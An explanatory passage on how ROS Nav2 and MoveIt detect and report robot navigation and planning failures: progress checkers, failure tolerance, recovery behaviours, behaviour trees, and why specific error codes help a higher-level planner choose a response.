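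Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* explains that robots handle long tasks, such as travelling ten metres, through programs called action servers. Another program sends the server a goal, which the server can reject at once or accept and start work on. The sender can cancel the goal later. Rejection suits requests the server can't process at all, but the software usually has to search for a path before it can detect that a place is unreachable.

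Once there is a path, a controller server generates the robot's speed and direction. ROS's *nav2_controller* describes two checks that run alongside it, which test whether the robot has reached the goal and whether it is making progress. By default, according to Nav2's source code, the robot must move at least 0.5 metres within 10 seconds to pass the progress check. This check can therefore end a stalled attempt long before an episode limit would.

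By default, Nav2's progress checker requires an average speed of at least 5 centimetres per second. In the forum question *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, ninamwa (2020) reported that navigation failed when the robot's speed was set too low. The robot was moving as instructed, but the software treated it as stuck. A robot that turns on the spot for a long time can also fail the check, so Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* also counts a rotation of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, as progress.

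The check can also miss a robot that is moving but getting no closer to its goal. Because the check measures only movement from an earlier position, a robot that wandered back and forth across a room could pass indefinitely.

A separate setting, the failure tolerance, limits how long the controller may keep failing to find a safe movement command before the server gives up. The sample settings in ROM Robotics' *D.9 Controller Server*, a third-party guide, use 0.3 seconds with 20 commands per second, which allows about six failed commands in a row. The progress check catches a different fault, such as when a robot's wheels spin and it goes nowhere even though it may be receiving valid commands.

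### From a closed door to an error code

Suppose a planner sends "go to the kitchen", and the kitchen door is closed. A typical Nav2 set-up would handle the directive like this:

1. A tool converts "the kitchen" into a position on the map, and the navigation server accepts the goal.
2. The path planner searches the map. If the map shows the closed door and there is no other route, the search fails with an error code for "no valid path".
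3. If the map dates from when the door was open, the search returns a path through the doorway. The robot drives there and stops when its sensors detect the door.
4. If the robot hasn't moved half a metre after ten seconds, the progress check ends the attempt with a code for "failed to make progress".
5. The software tries recovery behaviours, such as clearing old obstacles from the map, turning around, waiting, or backing up. It then tries the goal again.
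6. When it has used all its retries, it abandons the goal and returns the result to the planner.

These recovery behaviours make sense when a person is standing in the way or the sensors have detected an obstacle that isn't there, but none of them opens a door. If the software made seven attempts and each ended after ten seconds without progress, the robot would spend at least 70 seconds at the door, not counting the recovery behaviours.

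Nav2 arranges these steps in a behaviour tree, a structure that decides which action to run next according to whether earlier ones succeeded. A designer can place a timeout node above any action to stop it after a set time and report failure. Nodes report only that they are running, have succeeded or have failed, so the planner receives the cause of a failure only if the software stores the error code separately and passes it on.

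MoveIt, a common motion-planning system for ROS, lets the user set a similar limit on how long it may search for a robot arm's path. Many of its search methods try random arm positions, so running out of time doesn't prove that no path exists. MoveIt has separate codes for some more definite problems, such as a target position that would put the arm inside an obstacle. A longer search might solve a timeout, but a planner should choose a different target if the current one would cause a collision.

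### Many causes behind one message

Software between the robot and the planner often turns a detailed result into a single word. For "go to the kitchen", the word "failed" could cover all of these cases:

| Cause | More specific result | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen point is inside a wall | Goal occupied | Choose a free point nearby |
| The map shows a closed door | No valid path | Ask someone to open it |
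| The door closed after the robot made its map | No progress | Take a photo, then ask for help |
| Someone set the robot's speed very low | No progress | Allow more time |
| The planner cancelled the goal | Cancelled | Continue with the new plan |

A planner that receives only "failed" has to guess what to do next. Suppose it has four possible responses, only one of which works, and each takes 30 seconds to try. Trying them in random order without repeats takes 2.5 attempts, or 75 seconds, on average. An error code that identified the right response would reduce this to 30 seconds. A planner that repeats the original directive, like the small models in earlier tests, might never try another response.

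Different causes can produce the same error code. A closed door and a low speed limit both produce "no progress", and only a photo or a check of the settings would tell them apart. The codes also describe the robot's movement, so they can't give the planner a domain rule it lacks. A robot that puts soup in the fridge to heat it has still completed a valid navigation goal and a valid placement.

Specific error codes are easiest to provide for scripted skills and classical motion planners, because their programmers defined the ways they can fail. Learned controllers usually have no equivalent set of defined failures. If a VLA keeps trying to pick up a mug until time runs out, the software around it can report the timeout, but it needs a separate check of the scene to report that the mug was never on the table.
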